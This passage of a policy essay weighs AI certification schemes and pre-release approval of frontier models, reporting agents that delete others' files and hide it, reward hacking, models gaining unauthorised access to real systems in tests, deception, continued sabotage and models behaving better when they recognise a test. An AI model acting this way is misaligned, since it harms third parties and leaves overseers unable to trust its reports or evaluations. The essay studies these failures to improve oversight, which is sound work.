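The mark therefore meant that PIP had an acceptable design on file and a quality system that had passed announced inspections, but it did not guarantee that the implants on sale matched the design. The stand-alone AI systems that makers certify themselves will have even less outside scrutiny.

PIP fraudulently sold implants that did not match their technical file, but an AI company can create a similar mismatch by accident. If a vendor switches its hiring software to a newer model, the existing technical file describes a system that customers no longer use, much as Boeing's hazard table described an earlier version of MCAS. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but the maker is usually the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

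European law became stricter after PIP. Notified bodies must now visit medical-device makers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their products. The equivalent for AI would be to test the version customers are using, on a day the maker did not choose.

### AI Verify

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, launched AI Verify in 2022 and made the software freely available the following year. A company runs the software on its own computers to test a model's fairness, robustness and explainability, and answers questions about its processes. The tests and questions cover 11 principles, including safety and accountability, and the software turns the results into a report. AI Verify has no pass mark, and its creators state that it does not guarantee that a system is safe or free from bias.

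The main weakness of a self-run test is that the company can choose which result to publish. Suppose a fairness test finds an average gap of 6 percentage points between two groups of people, with a standard deviation of 2 points across datasets. If the company runs the test on ten datasets and publishes only the smallest gap, the report will show a gap of about 3 points on average, even though every figure in it is genuine. This doesn't matter when a company uses the test privately to find faults, but outsiders should give little weight to the report unless someone else chose the data.

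Singapore has since moved towards outside testing. In 2024 it added Project Moonshot, a tool for testing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A pilot in 2025 paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testers. The aim was to learn how to test such systems, and the pilot did not certify any of them.

### AIUC-1 and the insurer's incentive

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing what a product does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the standard in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 requirements in six areas, from security to effects on society. AIUC attacks the agent to find out whether it leaks data, invents facts, misuses its tools or obeys an attacker's instructions hidden in a document. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which helped develop the standard and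 now lets certified companies show its mark in a public registry, says AIUC repeats these attacks every quarter and the rest of the review every year.

Before the tests, AIUC looks for gaps and works with the vendor to close them, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide from Schellman, the first authorised auditor. Most organisations finish the process in four to eight weeks. Helping vendors close gaps probably makes some agents safer. But a certifier may be reluctant to fail a client it has helped to prepare, and buyers cannot judge how hard the test is if they never learn who failed it.

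Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and has no conflicts of interest. Zeltser is more cautious, because the vendor chooses the auditor and auditors compete for repeat business. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor also decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. Most importantly, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies.

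AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage. This is a good argument, and it recalls the fire insurers who first paid for UL's laboratory, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Suppose certifying and insuring a doubtful agent brings in $50,000, and the agent has a 3% chance of causing a $2 million claim. The expected cost is $60,000, so an insurer that bears all of it should expect to lose money and has a reason to refuse. If other insurers take on three quarters of the claim and AIUC still keeps the $50,000, its expected cost falls to $15,000 and it has a reason to accept.

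Insurance also gives AIUC no reason to care about harm that its policies exclude or that nobody can prove. In *AIUC $40m*, a commentary on the company's fundraising, Neely (2026) advises buyers to ask what the insurer has excluded and argues that with such insurance "the premium becomes the audit". A premium could be more informative than a certificate because it rises with the expected loss, but a buyer would need to see it and know what the policy covers.

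AIUC is also open about wanting to increase AI adoption. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards work together to "create confidence around AI adoption". AIUC earns more when more companies qualify, although insurance claims can later reduce those earnings. This incentive does not make its tests lax.

### What a pass mark would hide

Gray Swan launched its public tracker on 1 December 2026. It covers 17 sets of tests, one of which measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, known as reward hacking. Faisal describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

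The table shows what would happen to six of the 20 models in this test if a certifier replaced their scores with a pass mark.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | If up to 20% passes | If up to 5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Pass | Pass |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Pass | Pass |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Pass | Fail |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Pass | Fail |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Fail | Fail |
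| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Fail | Fail |

If a certificate allowed a cheating rate of up to 20%, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Hydrogen would both get it. Over ten tasks like those in the test, GPT-6.2 Astra would have about an 8% chance of cheating at least once, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen about an 87% chance. A 5% limit would separate them, but it would fail both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash without distinguishing between them. Either limit would also give makers little reason to improve a model once it had passed.

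Another advantage of published scores over certificates is that makers do not have to apply for them. Like crash-test programmes, Gray Swan publishes bad results as well as good ones, so adverse selection is much less of a problem. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has clients it might not want to offend.

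### What the scores leave out

The scores are less exact than they look. Given the margin of error, the true score for Claude Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is on either side of a 5% threshold. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of models with similar scores may be due to chance.

Results can also depend heavily on how the tester words the task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess as a test of "your ability", and Astra secretly used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition instructing it to rely on its own reasoning, it used a chess program in none of five attempts. That is a small sample, and a model that still cheated 45% of the time would have about a 5% chance of not cheating in any of the five, but the change is too large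 to put down to luck. A cheating rate therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and a customer who writes clearer instructions may get better behaviour.

A model's score on one danger is also a poor guide to its scores on others. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. Google's models resisted these attacks well even though some had cheated often. A Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), puts Gemini 4 Argon's chance of giving way to at least one of 15 attacks at 2.3%, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers should probably care more about this test than about cheating.

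Complaints from everyday use suggest that a test of cheating covers a small part of what goes wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled only 6% of them as reward hacking, compared with 43% as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions. It rated 121 incidents as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the collection cannot show which agents are safest without data on how much people use each one.

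Testers will also miss some bad behaviour. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its tests, and treats the resulting figures as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they do not end up in training data. This makes the scores harder to game, but also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are fair.

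Finally, scores are harder to understand than a mark. Fischer and colleagues showed 16 people who work with or study AI a colour-coded label with ratings for accuracy, robustness, speed and energy use. Participants liked being able to compare models quickly, but many found the measures confusing. One thought "robustness" meant that a model seldom made things up, when it referred to resistance to deliberately altered inputs. Several suggested adding a second page of explanations. A simple label that links to the full scores would suit buyers who want a quick answer as well as those who want the details.

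### Whether certified AI causes fewer incidents

No published study appears to show that AI systems with any of these certificates cause fewer incidents than systems without them. This is partly because the schemes are new. AIUC-1 dates from 2025, and the AI Act's high-risk rules have not yet taken effect. Incident records also rarely include how many systems are in use or whether they are certified.

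Such a study would need to be fairly large. If 4% of uncertified agents and 2% of certified ones caused a serious incident each year, researchers would have to follow about 1,100 of each for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An insurer is well placed to collect the data, because it knows which clients made claims and how much they used their agents. AIUC could publish its claims rate alongside the rate for an insurer that does not require certification, although the two sets of clients might differ in ways other than certification.

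### The case for labels as a start

Supporters of labels can accept all this and still argue that a weak scheme is better than none, because applying forces a company to write down what its system is for, what could go wrong and who is responsible. These records help investigators after an accident, and a company that writes a false one is easier to punish than one that wrote nothing. Uber had no formal safety plan for Arizona to examine in the Tempe case.

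Labels can also change what buyers expect. Schellman reports that large customers increasingly ask about AI governance before they buy, which gives vendors a commercial reason to do work they might otherwise skip. Fischer and colleagues found a similar effect on a smaller scale, with participants paying more attention to energy use after seeing it on a label. A label that draws attention to the wrong things can mislead buyers, so the choice of what to measure matters from the start.

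The most persuasive argument is that standards can become stricter, as the one for hair dryers did. Sensiba says that AIUC updates AIUC-1 every quarter to keep up with new research and incidents. But standards can also weaken, as TRUSTe's membership suggests, and companies that have paid for an easy certificate have a reason to oppose a harder one. A scheme could reduce that risk by announcing at the outset when its requirements will tighten. In the first year, the certifier might review documents and publish test scores without setting a pass mark. In the second, it might run unannounced tests on the version that customers use. From the third, it could refuse to certify systems with poor results and publish the refusals.

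## Approval of frontier AI models before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers, governments and outside testers evaluate these models before release to learn whether criminals could use them to break into computers or build weapons, and whether the models take harmful actions that nobody requested. The results can support an approval only if someone is prepared to stop a release because of them. Neither US federal law nor the European Union's AI Act requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. In June 2026, however, the US government got one company to withdraw a model and another to restrict one.

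### The executive order and its unpublished framework

The main federal measure is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models.

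A "covered" model is one that is good at hacking, so the label is closer to a warning than to a certificate. The process doesn't measure whether a model deceives its users or gives dangerous advice about biology, so a model below the threshold may still do either. The order also sets no standard that a covered model must meet, so a developer's truthful announcement that the government has tested its model doesn't show that the model passed anything.

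The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that earlier agreements, under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a federal standards institute access to new models, did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In May 2026 the government also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

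CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the administration had completed the voluntary framework, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed it at the White House. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not yet published it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety because UK AISI, a British government body, tests American models.

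Some of this is worth keeping secret, because developers could train a model on published test questions and hackers could learn from them. But a driving examiner can keep the route secret and still tell learners what counts as a failure. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a similar division for AI, with classified tests and a public threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their models.

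The framework may also be less voluntary than its name suggests. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The administration had already made Anthropic suspend access to its Fable model. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites both cases as proof that the order created an involuntary system of preapproval. The Center for American Progress, which is on the other side of American politics, also calls the framework voluntary in name only in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

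Both are right that the government can stop a release, but it lacks the part of a licensing system that would make a release informative. A rejected developer has no published standard to meet, and the order gives it no right that it could enforce in court. The two interventions show that officials sometimes refuse, so a release they allow is some evidence about hacking risk, though only the officials can estimate how strong that evidence is.

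### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the audits would be internal and external, and that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force. At the White House, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

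An accord can start to build confidence the day companies sign it, but it provides no evidence of safety until auditors report what they found. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That may be too harsh on the promise of outside audits. Whether those audits deserve trust will depend on who chooses the auditors, what they can inspect and whether they can publish unfavorable findings.

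### State laws and the EU AI Office

California, New York and Illinois have their own laws on frontier models. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the laws of California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks. California also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. New York requires these reports within 72 hours.

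These two laws regulate what developers disclose but let them decide whether to release a model. Disclosure is still more useful here than under the voluntary federal scheme for self-driving cars. A developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it has broken the law in California, and employees and outside researchers can compare the published framework with what the company does.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluations of a model, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes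 that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

On paper, this system is stronger than the American one because the duties are public and a law backs the power to remove a model. But the developer does the testing before release, and the Office usually acts afterwards. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off. It works much less well for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. If such a model turns out to be dangerous, a recall cannot remove the copies people have already downloaded, so only a review before release can prevent harm.

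### Proposals for an approving body

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 that the United States should regulate frontier models as the FAA regulates aircraft. Developers would have to submit models to technical testing and auditing, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that fell short. Anthropic's more detailed published framework would require each developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. That wording lets the company choose its evaluator, as Gujarat's old audit rules did.

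*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. Amodei opposes a general pause but proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

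The speed limit fills a gap in any system that checks models only at release. A developer can use a new model internally for months, to write code or run experiments, before releasing it to the public. If the model is dangerous, it could start causing harm during that time. Aircraft certification has no equivalent gap, because an airliner in a hangar does not help design its successor.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. Firms that deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA and pay its fees. It examines them and can fine, suspend or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. A similar body for AI could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier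 models, which governments struggle to do, and could change its tests faster than a legislature can change a law.

Pooled fees free an examiner from depending on any one client, as they did in Gujarat, but the frontier AI industry has few companies, while FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms. If six AI companies split the cost of a similar body equally, each would supply 17% of its budget, and a company that could leave at will would have considerable influence over it. Compulsory membership would remove that threat, but all six could still want the same lenient rule, so the government would still need the power to reject the body's standards.

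FINRA's record is also a reason to define such a body's remit carefully. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, partly because he ran the fraud through an advisory business outside their jurisdiction. The SEC had jurisdiction over that business but also missed it.

Another weakness is that outsiders see only what a developer shows them. Independent examiners inside companies would address this. Amodei proposed in an earlier essay that companies give such evaluators access similar to an employee's, and he says Anthropic has begun working with them. An examiner with that access could discover, for instance, that nobody reads a monitoring system's alerts. Boeing's authorised representatives also worked inside the company they judged, but they were its own employees. An AI examiner would need an employer other than the developer and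 the right to report outside the company.

The terms of a recent outside review show why those rights matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own risks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews, readers of a favourable one cannot know whether it blocked unfavourable ones. METR agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced the new arrangements for independent evaluators, and expects different terms in future.

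Grading the audit itself is one way to make such differences visible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels of assurance that range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. A reader could then tell whether an auditor spent two weeks with a company's documents or could inspect its computers at any time.

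The table compares the proposals with the existing federal framework. Some entries for Hassabis's body assume that it would copy FINRA.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who judges the model | What the public sees | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework of August 2026 | The government, for its own tests | The NSA and other agencies | Almost nothing | Nobody under the order, though officials have done so in practice |
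| Hassabis's industry body | AI companies, jointly | The body's examiners | Its rules and penalties | The body, if the law made companies join |
| Amodei's plan | Probably developers, who would engage the evaluators | Outside evaluators and the government | Test summaries, system cards and risk reports | The government |
| Examiners inside companies | Depends on the agreement | Evaluators with access like an employee's | Whatever the agreement allows | The company |

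The schemes are compatible. Examiners inside companies could gather the evidence, an industry body could pay them from a common pool, and a government agency could decide whether to approve the model. This would separate the party that pays from the party that can refuse approval more reliably than any of the proposals would alone.

### Incumbents, political leverage and delay

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories complained about the federal framework after the August meeting with the large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published. A company that has read the rules can design its next model to satisfy them, while competitors that haven't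 seen them have to guess what they require.

Even public rules can favour large companies, because much of the cost of a review is the same for everyone. A $5 million evaluation is 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, and 10% for one that brings in $50 million. Exempting small companies would solve that problem, but they can build dangerous models too, and an exemption could let one through. It would be safer to base the testing requirement on what a model can do and have the government or a shared fund pay for small developers' tests. The complaint that approval favours incumbents is therefore a strong argument against secret criteria and high fees, but a weaker one against testing.

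*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's plan outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December 2026, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed it as "regulatory capture". Anthropic could well gain from rules that its competitors find harder to meet. But a plan is not wrong because its author might profit, and Amodei also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Details such as who picks the evaluator and whether the regulator can overrule a company are a better test for capture. A law that let Anthropic choose its own evaluator would deserve more suspicion than a law that assigned one to it.

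The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries about the opposite danger, that the government would capture the companies. If the White House alone decides whether a developer can sell its model, an administration can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including restrictions on what the model may say. The institute points to China, whose government can veto the AI products its citizens use. This is a serious objection to the present arrangement, in which officials have applied pressure without published criteria. It is a weaker objection to an agency that must give reasons and whose refusals a court can review.

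Stratfor argues that limits on releases threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models. A 30-day review matters more for a model that may be replaced within months than for an airliner that will fly for decades. Delay can also lead to deaths or financial losses if a model would have helped doctors or engineers in the meantime. But part of the delay can help defend against hacking. A model that finds weaknesses in software is as useful to defenders as to attackers, so if hospitals and banks get it first, they can repair their systems before criminals have it. The order provides for this kind of early access.

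### What the 2026 incidents showed about testing

The value of an approval depends on how well tests before release predict how a model behaves after release. Some of the best evidence on this so far comes from two sets of incidents that occurred during tests in 2026.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, the cases occurred during tests built by an outside partner. The test instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did.

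That scan missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August, along with a fourth incident, because it was collecting material to share with METR, an outside organization. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February. The evidence was in the company's records before the release, but nobody noticed it for about seven months.

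Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring about the scale of the problem, but four in 481 million is not a useful failure rate, because in most of the transcripts the model had no chance to reach a real system. Having people or a different company's model review a random sample would also help, in case Claude overlooks conduct that Claude models are prone to.

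In the other incident, UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, deliberately allowing internet access. In 10 of the runs, a model took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The other models did so in only one of their 79 runs combined, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

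Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, so its evaluations had found them, but the findings had not led anyone to expect these consequences. This resembles Boeing's failure to act on its test pilot's slow response in the simulator.

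The incidents are also imperfect evidence about ordinary use. The testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking that come with released models, so a customer would have been less likely to see the same behaviour. In Anthropic's four cases, the instructions also said that the model could not reach anything outside the simulation. A model that treats its targets as simulated has less reason to avoid harming them, so some of the conduct might not have occurred if the targets had been identified as real. But a system that does harm whenever it mistakes a real situation for an exercise is not safe, since such mistakes will happen again.

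Rare faults are even harder to find in advance. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 tasks. Testers who give it 1,000 ordinary tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing no such harm. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day, it will do serious harm about 1,000 times a day. Testers can find faults sooner by choosing situations likely to provoke bad behaviour, as UK AISI's challenge evidently did, but they cannot infer from a rate of 21% in one demanding challenge how often the model would misbehave while answering emails.

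### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is central to a disagreement about whether newer models are safer.

The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports that Anthropic says its newer production models show less biased reasoning and that more training can reduce the problem, though it does not know exactly what causes it. In October, Anthropic and UK AISI each published an analysis of the incident in the institute's tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagreed on why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations were improved training and greater awareness of being tested, and UK AISI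 was more cautious about crediting the training.

Test results alone cannot establish whether a model is safe. In a hypothetical example, an older model never recognises a test and misbehaves in 20% of runs. Two newer models both appear to do much better. One has learned to behave well, while the other still misbehaves as often as the older model unless it recognises that it is being tested. It recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those.

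| | Older model | Newer model with better training | Newer model that recognises tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests it recognises | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Misbehaviour when it does not suspect a test | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Bad runs expected in 43 tests | About 9 | About 2 | About 2 |
| Misbehaviour in real use | 20% | 4% | 20% |

The two newer models get the same score, but one is five times as dangerous as the other in real use. Testers could tell them apart by looking only at the runs in which the model did not recognise the test. In 43 runs, the model that recognises most tests would have only about nine of these, and a 13% chance of behaving well in all nine. In 400 runs it would have about 80, and testers could expect it to behave badly in 16 of them, compared with about three if it had learned to behave well. The method fails if a model can recognise a test without showing any sign of it.

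In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company and found no confirmed attempts to sabotage safety research. But two Claude models could at least sometimes distinguish tests from real use, which makes the clean result harder to interpret. A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently in one, so the result is still some evidence against frequent sabotage.

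In later tests at UK AISI, no model sabotaged research on its own initiative, but most models sometimes continued sabotage that was already under way when they took over the work. An approval based only on tests of whether models start sabotage would have missed this problem.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August assessment that METR reviewed, concludes that severe and pervasive faults unknown to the company are very unlikely. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The conclusion rests partly on experience with earlier models and on how the company trained the new ones, so it would still have some support if some tests were unreliable. But an approving body that relied heavily on behavioural tests would then need to lower its confidence much more than Anthropic would.

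Testers can reduce the problem in several ways. They can build tests from records of real use, so that a test looks like ordinary work. They can also try to suppress a model's internal signs of suspicion and see whether its behaviour gets worse. The most reliable check, as with Volkswagen's diesel cars, is to measure behaviour outside the test, by monitoring a sample of real use after release and comparing it with the test results.

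### When tests stopped a release

OpenAI planned to release the model GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after its own safety tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

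OpenAI's decision to give up a planned product in a highly competitive market is good evidence that a developer's tests can have consequences, since a company running tests only for show would be unlikely to do this. It also makes OpenAI's later decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November somewhat more informative, because the company had recently shown that it would refuse to release a model. Astra cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's December tests, although one favourable score does not show that the delay was the reason.

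The case provides much less evidence about the industry. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and a competitor with the same results could have released its model. Nobody outside the company can tell how close earlier models came to failing. Because OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody will learn whether it would have done serious harm. An approving body has the same problem with every model it rejects, and critics who consider only the drawbacks of delay will always have more visible evidence.

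Repeated attempts can also weaken a test. In the earlier example, a strict test passed 80% of safe products and 5% of unsafe ones, a likelihood ratio of 16. If developers may try three times and the results are partly luck, 99% of safe models and 14% of unsafe ones eventually pass, and the ratio falls to about 7. The ratio falls further if developers train each new version on the faults the test found, since the model may learn to pass that test and little else. An approver should therefore publish the number of attempts and keep some tests that are never used to guide training.

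### Conditions for an informative approval

Published criteria would let outsiders judge how much a pass shows about a model's safety. Companies' own safety frameworks are a poor substitute at present. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies also wrote that they "may consider" major steps, a commitment they could hardly break. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that society should not accept high-stakes AI on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence. A criterion such as "no more than one unauthorised action in 1,000 runs of this class of task, with these safeguards on" could be verified even if the tasks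 stayed secret.

A dangerous model must also be likely to fail the test. The approver could measure this by planting faults, as in the study of website security seals. Developers would supply a mix of ordinary models and research models trained to deceive or to exceed their instructions, and the evaluators would not know which were which. If the evaluators passed 18 of 20 ordinary models and 4 of 20 faulty ones, the likelihood ratio of a pass would be 90% divided by 20%, or 4.5. The estimate would be rough with only 40 models, and planted faults might be easier to find than natural ones, but nobody currently publishes even a rough figure for any approval of a frontier model.

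An approval should state which version of the model it covers, with which tools and safeguards, and for which users. A model that is fairly safe as a chatbot can be dangerous as an agent with internet access and its safeguards switched off. OpenAI's initial release of GPT-5.6 to vetted organisations was a narrow approval in this sense, and an approver could sensibly widen the scope in steps as evidence accumulated. The approver would also have to make the scope clear to the public.

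Developers change their models often, so an approval can quickly go out of date. Repeating the full review after every change would be impractical, so an approver could run a short set of tests each time and repeat the full review only when the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or relaxes a safeguard. The approver, not the developer, should decide which changes require a full review.

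Finally, an approver needs data on incidents after release to find out whether its tests predict them. California, New York and the EU already require some incident reports. Tech Policy Press describes a bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders of serious incidents. Incident reports are useful for comparing models only if they come with figures on how much people use each model.

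An approver could also publish a forecast with each approval. If it expected five serious incidents in a model's first three months and 12 occurred, that would be a strong sign that it had underestimated the risk, since 12 or more would happen less than 1% of the time if the forecast were right and the incidents were independent. A single bad forecast might result from an unlucky choice of tests. After ten or twenty approvals, the public could compare the forecasts with the results to judge how far to trust the approver.
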